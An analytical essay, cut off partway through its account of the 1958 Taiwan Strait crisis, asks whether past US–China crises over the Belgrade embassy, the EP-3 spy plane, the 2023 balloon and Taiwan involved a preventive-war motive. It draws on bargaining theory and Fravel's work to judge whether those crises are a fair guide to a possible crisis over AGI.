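# Preventive-War Motives in Past US–China Crises and in a Possible Crisis over AGI

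## Preventive war and how to recognise its motive

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects the balance of power to turn against it and would rather fight before that happens. Historians see this reasoning behind many decisions to go to war, including Japan's attack on Russia in 1904 and Germany's conduct in the summer of 1914. The idea now comes up in discussions of the United States and China because both are developing artificial intelligence that some people expect to give its owner a large and perhaps permanent lead in power.

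The technology in question is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) defines as AI that can match or exceed human performance across a broad spectrum of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, requiring AI to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, and adds that far more capable systems ("superintelligence") may follow soon after.

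Recent confrontations between Washington and Beijing all ended without war, but there is an argument against using them to judge the danger of a crisis over AGI. Its first premise is that past US–China crises lacked a preventive motive, because they were about apologies, sovereignty and the return of crews, which diplomats can settle. Its second premise is that a crisis over AGI would have this motive, because the side that was behind would fear lasting subordination to a rival that gained a dominating lead and kept it. If both premises are right, the past crises are a poor reference class (the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new outcome is), and their peaceful endings are weak evidence about how a crisis over AGI would end.

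Different writers supply the two halves. Pottinger and Turpin (2024), who both worked on China policy at the US National Security Council, come close to the first in *The Myth of Accidental Wars*. They write that there was no serious possibility of war after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or the collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane in 2001. They think leaders start wars when they expect strategic gains that peace cannot bring, and that neither incident offered any. But they blame wars mostly on optimism about winning and give fear of decline only a small part, so they are not quite claiming that a preventive motive was missing.

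The second half of the argument concerns a government's fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes in detail. Such an advantage is the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. A government that expected a rival to use it to threaten its country's survival might accept a risk of nuclear war to stop the rival. This half of the argument requires only that governments believe in the danger, whether or not it is real. Patell and Guest are unsure that the advantage is technically possible, and James Fearon, in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation.

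### Prevention and preemption

The political scientist Jack S. Levy gave the standard description of the preventive motive in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987). He traced it to leaders' perception that their state's military power and potential are declining relative to a rising adversary's, and to their fear of the consequences. His later essay *Preventive War* lists these consequences as less bargaining leverage, growing demands from the adversary, and perhaps a later war on worse terms. The main issue on this path to war is power, and particular quarrels matter less.

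Preventive war differs from preemption, in which a state strikes first because it thinks the enemy is about to attack. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967 was preemptive. Its 1981 strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, because Iraq was still years away from being able to have a bomb. A state that preempts would often prefer no war at all, whereas a state that starts a preventive war wants one soon to avoid a worse one later. Many people use the terms loosely. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, for example, uses "pre-emptive war" for a war to keep a rival from reaching superintelligence, which would be preventive by Levy's definitions.

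Levy prefers to speak of a preventive motive rather than a preventive type of war, because wars usually have several causes and he can think of no case in which this motive alone would have been enough. A state can therefore have the motive and still not fight. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States let first the Soviet Union and then China acquire nuclear weapons. So a peaceful outcome does not show that the preventive motive was absent.

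The motive also varies in strength. Levy expects it to be stronger when the coming shift in power is large, fast and permanent, when leaders think a later war is likely, and when they think they could win now without unbearable losses. Even a limited shift can create the motive if the rival is about to cross a threshold, most clearly that of acquiring nuclear weapons. The motive is weaker when leaders expect the shift to reverse. Levy attributes Britain's appeasement of Germany in the mid-1930s largely to a belief that Germany's advantage would be temporary.

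The argument depends on how broadly we define prevention. Jonathan Renshon, whom Levy cites, includes action against any grave threat to national security, including a loss of status or prestige. Under that definition, a quarrel over an apology could qualify, since a government may fear losing standing with its own public and other states. The first half of the argument would then fail almost by definition. Levy objects that such definitions group too many different causes together, and he limits the term to military power, which makes the argument worth testing.

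### Why a rising state's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments with a fair idea of how a war would go should prefer a settlement that gives each side roughly what it would have won by fighting. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), asked why they sometimes fail to reach one.

One of his answers is private information. In 1904 Japan's leaders knew their army was better than the Russians thought. The Russians had no reason to believe them if they said so, and they could not prove it without giving away their plans. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan attacked.

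His other answer is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even if both sides have complete information. Suppose a rising state offers a declining one a generous deal that both would prefer to fighting, if it lasted. Next year the rising state will be stronger and able to demand better terms for itself, and no court or world government can make it keep the original deal. The declining state can foresee this and may choose to fight while its chances are still good.

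Preventive war does not require either state to be aggressive or deceitful. Fearon points out that the declining state need not fear an attack, only the peace it will later have to accept. His example is Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990. Even if Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have gained great leverage over a country that relied on oil. If the sources of power can be transferred, the rising state may give some of them up to avoid an attack. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory allowed its rivals matching gains, as an example of this.

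Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, showed that the same mechanism explains more than preventive war. The surplus from peace is what remains of everything there is to divide after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more than that surplus from one period to the next. A large first-strike advantage works in the same way, because a state that waits gives the advantage to its enemy. Bargaining can also break down over things that are themselves sources of power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938 or the Golan Heights in 1967, because one concession weakens the state that makes it and invites the next demand.

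Powell also explains why the two kinds of problem need different remedies. Through the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, and it made concessions partly to find out. It became more willing to fight as it learned that he wanted more than it was willing to concede. Hotlines and candid talks can clear up a misunderstanding, but they do much less when a state understands its position and expects it to worsen.

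### A worked example

A simplified version of Fearon's model illustrates how large the decline has to be. Two states divide a stake worth 1 in every period. The declining state would win a war with probability p if it fought now, and with a lower probability p′ if it waited. The winner keeps the whole stake from then on. War reduces the declining state's payoff by d per period. That state values each period at a fraction δ of the one before, so a δ close to 1 means it is patient.

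Attacking now is worth, as an average per period:

p − d

The best peace on offer comes in two parts. Today the rising state can hand over the entire stake. From the next period it is stronger and will concede only what the declining state could get by fighting at that point, which is p′ − d, or nothing if that number is negative. The average per period is:

(1 − δ) + δ · max(p′ − d, 0)

The declining state attacks if the first figure is larger than the second. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, three cases look like this:

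| Chance of winning later (p′) | Cost of war (d) | Attack now | Best peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.28 | Attack |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Peace |

In the first row, getting everything today does not make up for a poor bargain in every later period. In the second row, the decline is smaller and peace narrowly survives. With these numbers, the tipping point is a later chance of winning of about 0.43. The third row is closer to the situation of nuclear powers, where war is so destructive that the state keeps the peace even though it expects to have no chance of winning later. If d were greater than p, attacking would have negative value, and no decline could lead the state to attack.

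These results depend on some strong assumptions. The first is that the shift happens in a single jump. If the fall from 0.50 to 0.30 were spread over four steps of 0.05, the declining state would never attack, because no single step would be large enough. The second is that the rising state can concede the whole stake today. If it could concede only half, peace in the second row would be worth 0.365 and the declining state would attack. The third is that the rising state makes all the later offers, so it keeps the whole gain from avoiding war. If the declining state made those offers instead, and the rising side would also lose 0.10 by fighting, peace in the first row would be worth 0.46 and the declining state would not attack.

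Patience can also, perhaps surprisingly, make war more likely. With δ at 0.99, the small decline in the second row leads to war (0.40 against about 0.36), because a patient state gives more weight to the worse years ahead. The model also assumes that the worst outcome for the loser is to get none of the stake. A government that saw subordination to an AGI-armed rival as worse than that would value peace even less.

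### Five tests for the motive

Governments do not publish their values of p and δ, but five questions help to tell whether a preventive motive was at work in an actual crisis.

1. What did the state demand? Levy notes that a preventer basically wants the war, so it would demand enormous concessions and make few of its own to avoid one. A demand that a rival dismantle a weapons programme fits that pattern. A demand for an apology does not, however angry the people making it.

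2. Could a concession have satisfied it? An apology or a returned crew is complete on delivery, and neither side has to trust the other afterwards. A promise of future restraint is exactly what a rising state cannot make believable. The kind of concession therefore matters: a state that would settle only for a transfer of power itself may well have had the motive.

3. Did its leaders speak of future decline? Levy warns that behaviour alone cannot settle the matter, since the same moves can come from different motives, and that one has to look at what decision-makers were thinking. Private records are better evidence than speeches. A leader bent on conquest may plead prevention as an excuse, and a leader with a preventive motive may hide it. In 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, insisted on letting Russia mobilise first, partly so that German Social Democrats would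 see the war as defensive.

4. Where did the time pressure come from? Urgency by itself proves nothing, because Swaine, in *Understanding the Historical Record*, a study of crises between the two countries, counts it among the features that define any political-military crisis. In a preventive crisis the clock is the rival's growth. German leaders in 1914 were looking ahead to 1917, when Russia would have finished reforming its army and modernising its railways. Angry crowds or a detained crew create pressure of another sort.

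5. Did the state aim its force at the source of the rival's growth? Israel did so in Iraq in 1981, and again in 2007 when it struck a facility in Syria. Here a yes is worth more than a no. Japan in 1941 feared that it could not keep up with American economic power, yet it bombed the American fleet and not the factories.

When the answers conflict, good evidence on the third question should usually count for most, because the motive depends on what leaders believed.

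### Two levels of motive

A state can fear decline on two scales. A general preventive motive is the fear that a rival's overall power will grow too great to match. A dispute-level preventive motive is the fear of permanently losing ground in one dispute, whatever happens to overall power. For example, China could be gaining on the United States by every measure of national power and still worry that Taiwan was moving towards permanent separation. The political scientist M. Taylor Fravel has built a theory of China's use of force around fears of this second kind.

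The bargaining logic is the same whether the stake is a whole international order or a single island, but the tests for a preventive motive can give different results. A government with a dispute-level motive may demand something quite narrow, and its leaders may talk about the future with great anxiety without mentioning the global balance. If the record contained such motives, it would be wrong to say that past crises lacked a preventive motive. It could still be right to say that they lacked a general one, which is the kind people have in mind when they worry about AGI.

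The two levels can also overlap. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so in an AI race, control of the island would affect overall power as well as sovereignty. Rendall and colleagues expect such a race to make a crisis there more likely to escalate to war.

### The crises

The cases that can test the first half of the argument run from 1950 to 2023:

- In late 1950 China entered the Korean War as American-led forces advanced towards its border.
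- In 1954–55 and again in 1958 China shelled islands just off its coast that the rival Chinese government on Taiwan held with American support.
- Between 1960 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before it could produce a bomb.
- In 1995–96 China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan, and the United States sent aircraft carriers.
- In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia.
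- In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 spy plane, whose crew China then held after an emergency landing.
- In February 2023 the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory.

These cases were not equally dangerous. Swaine distinguishes full-blown crises, in which the parties believe there is a threat of significant military conflict, from near crises, in which there is no realistic probability of such conflict. He classes the three Taiwan Strait confrontations as full-blown crises, though he adds that many American officials considered the one in 1995–96 less serious. He classes the embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision as near crises. Whatever the motives involved, the near crises are therefore doubtful guides to a crisis over AGI, because an incident that was never likely to lead to war is weak evidence of what restrains governments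 when war is a real possibility.

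## The embassy bombing, the spy plane and the balloon

The crises of 1999, 2001 and 2023 best support the claim that past US–China crises lacked a preventive motive. Each began with an accident or an intrusion, and the two governments then argued mostly about who was to blame and what the guilty side owed.

### Belgrade, May 1999

Late on 7 May 1999, six weeks into NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The attack killed three Chinese journalists and injured more than 20 others. Relations were already poor. China considered the air campaign illegitimate because NATO had not taken it to the UN Security Council, and a month earlier President Clinton had turned down Premier Zhu Rongji's terms for China to join the World Trade Organization (WTO).

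Tens of thousands of people protested at American and other NATO missions in six Chinese cities. Protesters trapped Ambassador James Sasser in his embassy for several days and badly damaged the consul general's residence in Chengdu, according to *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade*, a briefing for the US Congress (Dumbaugh 2000).

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing*, Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan presented Sasser with four demands on 10 May: an official public apology, a thorough investigation, prompt publication of the findings and severe punishment of the perpetrators. The same day, China suspended high-level military exchanges and the dialogue on human rights, and postponed consultations on arms control and non-proliferation. It later stopped US Navy visits to Hong Kong and left the WTO talks idle.

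American officials had begun apologising on the first day, but the Chinese leadership found their words inadequate. Wu (2008), in *Managing Crisis and Sustaining Peace between China and the United States*, explains that a formal apology in Chinese implies taking responsibility, whereas the defence secretary and the CIA director said only that they "deeply regret" the loss of life. Clinton offered his regrets in an informal exchange with reporters, in which he also defended the air strikes. Wu draws heavily on *Managing Sino-American Crises*, a 2006 volume of case studies that Swaine edited with Zhang Tuosheng and Danielle Cohen. One of its studies concludes that White House officials probably underestimated how strongly China would react.

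Clinton said "I apologize" in public on 10 May. Chinese media first reported the American apologies the next day, and President Jiang Zemin finally took a call from Clinton on 14 May.

In mid-June a State Department envoy, Thomas Pickering, went to Beijing with the results of the American inquiry. Pickering (1999), in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*, described three failures:

- CIA officers wanted to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. They had its street address but no coordinates. An officer in Washington estimated the position by comparing house numbers on parallel streets, a method soldiers use to find rough locations in the field, and picked out the embassy, about 300 metres from the real target.
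- The military's databases, including its list of buildings not to bomb, still had the embassy at an address it had left in 1996.
- The officials who reviewed the target checked it against those same databases. One intelligence officer suspected that it was the wrong building, but after a series of missed phone calls his doubts never reached the commanders.

China rejected this explanation. In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, but China rejected these measures too and again demanded punishment.

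The two governments did agree on compensation. The United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured, which it called a "voluntary humanitarian payment" to avoid admitting legal liability. In December 1999 it agreed to seek $28 million from Congress for the embassy building, and China agreed to pay $2.87 million for the damage to American missions. Dumbaugh notes that this settlement presumed an end to Chinese demands for explanation, apology or punishment. By then the two countries had agreed on terms for China's WTO membership, and military talks resumed in January 2000. China restored the relationship without receiving an explanation it believed or the punishments it wanted.

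### The spy plane, April 2001

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3, a propeller plane used to intercept military communications, collided with a Chinese F-8 fighter about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter crashed and its pilot, Wang Wei, died. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing at a Chinese military airfield on the island, and China held its crew of 24 for 11 days.

The two governments never agreed on what caused the collision. The United States said Wang Wei flew within ten feet of the EP-3, then within five, and misjudged his third pass. China said the EP-3 turned suddenly into a fighter that was flying 400 metres away. Paul Godwin, in a chapter of Scobell and Wortzel's *Chinese National Security Decisionmaking Under Stress* (2005), finds the Chinese distance impossible to believe. He thinks the second Chinese pilot may have made an honest mistake, because the EP-3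 did swing hard to the left just after the impact.

The crisis started badly, partly because it began on a Sunday. Ambassador Joseph Prueher asked for a meeting at once but could not find anyone at the Foreign Ministry. Most senior leaders were out of town planting trees for Arbor Day, according to the diplomats' recollections in ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). About 12 hours passed before an official received Prueher. By then the US Pacific Command had already called publicly for the return of the crew and aircraft.

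Both sides' demands grew over the next two days. Washington wanted access to the crew and then their release, and it wanted the plane returned without Chinese inspectors boarding it. The Pentagon moved three destroyers closer to Hainan. China first asked for an explanation, and a day later for an apology and an admission of responsibility. After President Bush issued a stern public statement, Jiang also demanded an immediate end to American surveillance flights near the Chinese coast.

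Both sides then became more flexible. The White House withdrew the destroyers on 3 April and rejected a proposal to send an aircraft carrier group. Chinese leaders had concluded early on that the collision was an accident and that they should settle it soon. According to Wu, they separated the crew from the other issues with the formula "you apologize, we release the crew members", and left the plane and the flights for later. After Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote to Vice Premier Qian Qichen on 4 April, the negotiators agreed on five steps. China would first publish a paragraph of Powell's letter expressing regret over the loss of the pilot, and the United States would then make an official statement in a letter from Prueher. After that, China would release the crew, the two sides would meet to discuss how to avoid accidents, and China would return the plane.

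### What the letter said and how each side read it

Tang (2009), in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States*, lists what China wanted in the letter. It was to contain an apology in ordinary English for the collision, the loss of the pilot and the unauthorised landing. It was also to contain an admission that the plane had entered Chinese territory without permission, and thanks for the good treatment of the crew. His account of the drafts shows how the wording changed:

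1. On the evening of 5 April the Americans offered only "concern" for the pilot.
2. The next morning they expressed regret to his family and comrades but said they could not apologise for an accident.
3. That evening they sent a draft which they said Bush had approved and would not change.
4. On 7 April they went further towards an apology, but they also wanted China to let the plane leave by 7 May.
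5. On 8 April they used the words "very sorry", added thanks for the crew's treatment and dropped the deadline for the plane.
6. The final draft contained small changes that the Americans had asked for.

*Letter from Ambassador Prueher to Chinese Minister of Foreign Affairs Tang* (Prueher, 2001) uses "very sorry" twice. Prueher first asks Tang to tell the Chinese people and Wang Wei's family that the Americans are very sorry for their loss, a condolence one can offer without having caused the death. He is then very sorry that the entry into Chinese airspace and the landing "did not have verbal clearance". That concedes a breach of procedure, but he also says that the aircraft was severely crippled and followed international emergency procedures.

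Prueher does not accept blame for the collision in his letter. He writes that the full picture is still unclear and leaves the causes to a meeting on 18 April. Tang remembers the Americans agreeing to say that the plane had entered "without permission", but the published English text says only that the entry did not have verbal clearance, which is milder. On surveillance flights, Prueher acknowledges only that China intends to raise them at the meeting.

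The Chinese translations left further room for disagreement. Jiang had used the word *daoqian*, to apologise, in his demand. According to the Los Angeles Times' *'Very Sorry' Proves to Be Key Phrase*, the US embassy translated "very sorry" as *feichang baoqian*, while Chinese state media used *shenbiao qianyi*, which means to express a profound apology but can suggest reservations. A language expert told the newspaper that, strictly speaking, there was no real difference between *baoqian* and *daoqian*. All three phrases contain the character *qian*, which implies that the speaker is at fault, and the expert doubted that the two sides could have resolved the dispute without it.

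Each government could therefore tell its public that it had stood firm. The White House had insisted on 4 April that the United States "did nothing wrong" (*White House Report on China, Wednesday, April 4, 2001*, 2001). Four days later Powell said on television that American expressions of sorrow "can't be seen as an apology, accepting responsibility". In China, Sina reported the letter together with Tang's demands that the United States take full responsibility and stop its reconnaissance. Tang's memoir has a chapter heading about the United States being "forced into an apology". The crew flew home on 12 April.

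The United States did not get the aircraft back until July. The Congressional Research Service's *China-U.S. Aircraft Collision Incident of April 2001* (2001) reports that the Pentagon wanted to repair the plane and fly it out, which would have been quickest and cheapest. Beijing refused, after the United States had resumed surveillance flights near China on 7 May. The Americans offered to carry Chinese observers and keep the spying equipment switched off. Tang writes that letting the plane fly home would have been like acting as if nothing had happened. American technicians eventually cut it into pieces, and a chartered Russian cargo plane carried them out. China then sent a bill for about $1 million, including the cost of detaining the crew. The Pentagon offered $34,567, which it called non-negotiable, and China rejected the offer.

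An end to the surveillance flights would have mattered more to the military balance than anything else China asked for. China released the crew without getting it, and after the flights resumed, it did not detain the aircraft to try to stop them.

### The balloon, February 2023

In late January 2023 a large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska, crossed western Canada and drifted over Montana, where the US Air Force keeps nuclear missiles in silos. On 2 February the Pentagon announced that it was tracking a surveillance balloon. China's Foreign Ministry replied that the balloon was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, which the wind had blown off course. The ministry expressed regret for the unintended entry. American officials rejected this explanation, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed an imminent trip to Beijing. On 4 February an American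 fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina.

Neither government needed much from the other. The United States wanted the overflight to stop and ended it by shooting the balloon down. China, which had asked for calm handling, called the shootdown an overreaction and refused a call between the two defence ministers. The United States put six Chinese organisations on an export blacklist for supporting military balloon programmes. President Biden said he would not apologise for the shootdown, and China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, told Blinken in Munich that the United States should repair the damage it had done.

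Blinken made his trip in June, and both governments moved on without a letter or payment to settle the affair. Later that month the Pentagon said the balloon had not collected intelligence while it was over the United States.

### The five tests

Applying the five tests to these crises gives the following answers:

| Test | Embassy bombing, 1999 | EP-3, 2001 | Balloon, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did they demand? | China: apology, inquiry, publication, punishment | China: apology, end to flights. US: crew and plane | US: end to the overflight. China: restraint |
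| Could a concession satisfy them? | Mostly. China resumed ties without the punishments it wanted | Yes for the crew. The dispute over flights continued | Neither side made a major concession |
| Did leaders speak of future decline? | They criticised American "hegemonism", but also stressed China's growth | China worried about being called a "strategic competitor" | China complained of containment in general |
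| Where did the time pressure come from? | Angry crowds | The detained crew | The balloon's path and the publicity |
| Did they use force against the source of a rival's growth? | No | No | No, only against a balloon |

China's demand that the US end its surveillance flights comes closest to a preventive demand, because it was about future military advantage rather than amends for the collision. China at first made ending the flights a condition for releasing the crew, but within days it dropped that condition and asked only for an apology.

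### Was there a fear of containment underneath?

The main reason to suspect that the 1999 dispute over an apology was also about power is that Chinese leaders did not think the bombing was an accident. A senior officer told Wu that when the leaders met the morning after the attack, they believed it was intentional. Wu writes that their reaction rested mainly on the assumption that "rogue elements" in the American military and intelligence services had plotted it. Pickering tried to rebut this by pointing out that some of the database errors went back to 1997, when nobody could have foreseen the war.

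The motive depends on what Chinese leaders thought the attack meant. State newspapers described it as punishment for opposing the war in Kosovo. A government that believes a rival deliberately bombed its embassy has good reason to be angry and to want to show resolve, but this does not imply that it expects to be weaker in ten years.

China had a deeper worry about precedent, though. Dumbaugh describes Chinese press accounts that compared Kosovo's wish for independence with separatism in Tibet, Xinjiang and Taiwan. Wu adds that China feared the United States might one day attack it on the pretext of protecting minorities. This comes close to a dispute-level preventive motive, because a lasting American right to intervene could have weakened China's hold on those territories. China threatened to use its Security Council veto against any UN peace plan for Yugoslavia until the bombing stopped.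 But its four demands over the embassy did not require the United States to give up such interventions in future.

The worry also set off a broader debate in Beijing. In 1985 Deng Xiaoping had declared that the major powers were mainly interested in peace and economic development, which meant China could concentrate on growing. By 1999 some Chinese analysts thought American interventions and stronger American alliances had proved him wrong. If China's leaders had concluded that the United States was about to block China's rise, they might have had a preventive motive even though China was the rising state.

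China's leaders seem to have concluded that they should keep building the country's strength. Godwin argues that Jiang wanted to look tough while keeping the American trade, investment and technology that China's development depended on. In a speech on 13 May, Jiang condemned American "hegemonism" but called building China's strength the central task, which he said required opening wider to the outside world. A government that expects to be in a better position later has a reason to wait. Tang's memoir fits this reading. He calls the eight years of the Bush presidency an extremely important strategic opportunity for China, although he wrote that afterwards, when he knew how well China had done.

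Chinese officials feared containment in 2001. Tang worried about Bush's description of China as a "strategic competitor", and Wu reports that the Pentagon was planning a major change in strategy with China as the primary target. Washington may therefore have had a preventive motive too, since it had more to lose from a shift in power towards China. But the administration's immediate aims in the crisis were to get its crew and plane back. Its concern about China's rise affected its long-term military planning far more than its terms for ending the dispute.

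The surveillance flights were clearly part of a military rivalry. The Congressional Research Service describes one interpretation in which Beijing used the collision to push the American military away from China's coast and complicate American plans for defending Taiwan. That would be a motive about power, but mainly a wish to gain more of it. The same study offers several other explanations, including an attempt to cover up the pilot's error and the internal politics of the Chinese leadership.

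The reported flight numbers don't suggest a sudden change in the balance either. A Chinese military official said there were about 200 flights a year in 1997–99 and four or five a week in late 2000, a rate of 208 to 260 a year. That is an increase of between 4 and 30 per cent. Chinese officers also complained that the planes were coming closer, which may have bothered them more than the number of flights.

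By 2023 the United States and China were competing much more openly over future power. The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips four months before the balloon appeared, and a month after US forces shot it down, Xi Jinping publicly accused Western countries, led by the United States, of trying to contain China. Yet China's protests over the balloon focused on the use of force against what Beijing called a civilian craft. The rivalry made both sides more suspicious, but they did not try to settle it through this dispute.

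### How much silence proves

Much of the evidence for Chinese thinking comes from official statements, interviews and memoirs. Tang published his account in a Communist Party journal, where he would have been unlikely to say so if Chinese leaders had considered a war. The Congressional Research Service warned in 2001 that interactions among Chinese leaders were largely secret. The lack of any statement about a closing window is therefore, on its own, weak evidence against a preventive motive.

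The leaders' actions are better evidence. On 4 April 2001, while the crew was still detained, Jiang left as planned on a 13-day tour of Latin America. The government had provided buses for student protesters in 1999, but in 2001 it forbade students from demonstrating. It also accepted a letter that fell short of the apology it had asked for. A government looking for an excuse to fight would have had little reason to do these things.

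A Chinese fear of losing time does appear in the literature on an earlier crisis. Swaine, in *Sino-American Crisis Management and the U.S.-Japan Alliance*, writes that after Vietnam seized Cambodia, Chinese leaders believed they faced a closing window of opportunity, and that this weakened their self-restraint. China invaded Vietnam in 1979. By contrast, he describes limited aims and significant restraint in the embassy bombing and the EP-3 collision. Because scholars have identified a closing window elsewhere, its absence from accounts of the 1999 and 2001 crises is somewhat more informative.

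A harder problem is that China was much weaker than the United States in 1999 and 2001. Levy would expect a state in that position to have a weak preventive motive. Chinese leaders could have greatly feared American dominance and still acted as they did, because fighting would only have made things worse. They could build up their forces instead. Godwin notes that China's defence white paper of October 2000 identified the United States as the main threat to its security and called for stronger military capabilities.

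China was weak during the embassy bombing and spy plane crises, so its restraint then is a poor guide to what a stronger China would do if it feared permanent subordination. It was far stronger by 2023, but losing a balloon gave it very little reason to fight.

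## Whether China used force over Korea and Taiwan to stop a decline

China's leaders used force over Korea and Taiwan, which mattered far more to them than a spy plane or a balloon. In 1950 and again in 1954, Mao Zedong told colleagues privately that waiting would be a mistake. If he acted because he feared decline, then the claim that past US–China crises lacked a preventive motive is wrong about the most dangerous ones.

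### Fravel's theory

*Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) gives the most detailed version of this objection. Fravel asks why China used force over a piece of land at some times and not at others. The land's value cannot explain the timing, because it hardly changes. Taiwan mattered to Beijing in every year after 1949, yet China started major crises over it only in 1954, 1958 and 1995.

His explanation is that China fought when its bargaining power in a dispute was falling. Bargaining power has two components:

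1. The amount of the contested land that a state holds.
2. The state's ability to project military power over the whole disputed area, including the parts it does not hold. Only the local balance counts here, so a large country with many commitments can still be weak in a particular place.

A rival can damage a state's position by sending troops, building fortifications or buying new weapons. It can also do so politically, for example by holding elections on the disputed land or declaring it part of its own territory. The state losing ground then becomes pessimistic about diplomacy, and doing nothing starts to look worse in the long run than fighting now. It can seize land, or use limited force to show that it will resist. Fravel expects the effect to be strongest when the state already holds little of the land, when the land is valuable, and when the state has other troubles at home or abroad.

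This is Levy's preventive logic applied to a single dispute, but a state that uses force as a signal hopes its rival will back off, while a state acting preventively in Levy's sense wants the war.

Fravel counts 23 Chinese territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005. China offered concessions in 17 of them and used force in six, a total of 16 times. He counts a decision to use force only if it involved at least a battalion or its naval equivalent, and he includes occupations and blockades as well as battles.

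| Dispute | Uses of force | Fravel's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1950–54, 1954, 1955, 1958, 1995–96 | Decline, though the first was a continuation of the civil war |
| Border with India | 1959–61, 1962, 1967, 1986 | Decline from 1962 on. Before that, a race for empty land that India was losing |
| Border with Vietnam | 1980, 1981, 1984 | Rivalry with Vietnam and the Soviet Union, not decline |
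| Spratly Islands | 1988, 1994 | Decline in 1988. The evidence for 1994 is thin |
| Border with the Soviet Union | 1969 | Decline |
| Paracel Islands | 1974 | Decline |

The pattern fits the theory fairly well. On land, China fought only neighbours strong enough to challenge its hold on the border, and it made generous deals with weak ones. At sea, it fought where it held little or none of what it claimed. The land it took by force was less than 3 per cent of the total in dispute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that China seizes territory whenever it can.

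The numbers are weaker evidence about China's behavior toward the United States. Decline explains roughly ten of the sixteen uses of force, but only three of those, the crises over Taiwan, directly involved the United States. "Decline" is also broad enough to include a treaty, a delivery of aircraft, a visa or an opinion poll, so a historian looking back from a crisis will nearly always find an example. And China did not use force after some declines, such as the 1992 agreement by the United States to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, the largest arms package since 1979. What Chinese leaders told one another during each crisis is therefore better evidence than the pattern.

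### The treaty of 1954

After losing the civil war in 1949, Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan but kept several islands close to the mainland. One of them, Jinmen, is less than two miles from the Chinese coast and about 140 miles from Taiwan. China began shelling Jinmen heavily on 3 September 1954.

Fravel finds several reasons why Beijing thought its position was getting worse. American deliveries of fighter aircraft to Taiwan had risen sharply from 1953, which threatened China's ability to control the air over the strait. Washington and Taipei were negotiating a defence treaty, and by early summer 1954 their officials were discussing it publicly. The United States had already signed security treaties with Japan, South Korea and several other countries in the region. The division of Vietnam that summer, after those of Germany and Korea, suggested that Taiwan's separation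 might also become permanent.

On 7 July, Mao told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that Taiwan was a long-term problem but that China had to find some way to stop the treaty. He said China was already about six months late in publicly raising the island's liberation, and that further delay would be a serious political mistake. The Politburo approved a propaganda campaign and told the army to plan the shelling of Jinmen and the capture of other coastal islands. The army planned to start in early August, but floods delayed it.

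These remarks are good evidence on the most important of the five tests for a preventive motive, which is whether leaders spoke of future decline. Mao expected a particular event to weaken China's claim to Taiwan for a long time, and he wanted to act before it happened. However, he was not talking about the growth of American power in general.

The Chinese also tried to avoid a war with the United States. *China versus the United States*, a study of China's behaviour in the years when the United States had nuclear weapons and China did not, describes how Beijing began with public warnings and then chose targets well away from American forces.

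The bombardment failed to stop the treaty, which Washington and Taipei signed in December. China also hurried to limit the treaty's scope. On 30 November the chief of the general staff, Su Yu, ordered an attack on the small island of Yijiangshan for around 20 December, to force the two allies to leave the coastal islands out of the treaty. Chinese troops took the island almost a month late, on 18 January 1955, killing 567 Nationalist soldiers and capturing 519. The United States then evacuated the Nationalists from nearby islands, and China occupied those too.

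### Mixed motives in 1958

China's second bombardment of Jinmen began on 23 August 1958 and also hit the island of Mazu. In two months it killed or wounded nearly 2,500 Nationalist personnel.

Beijing's position had continued to weaken after 1955. In March 1957 China learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-capable Matador missiles on Taiwan. China's offer of "peaceful unification" had failed. In December it broke off talks with the United States in Geneva because Washington had replaced its ambassador with a more junior official. In January 1958 there were reports that the Americans might extend their treaty commitment explicitly to Jinmen. Premier Zhou Enlai warned in February that American policy threatened to make "two Chinas" a reality.

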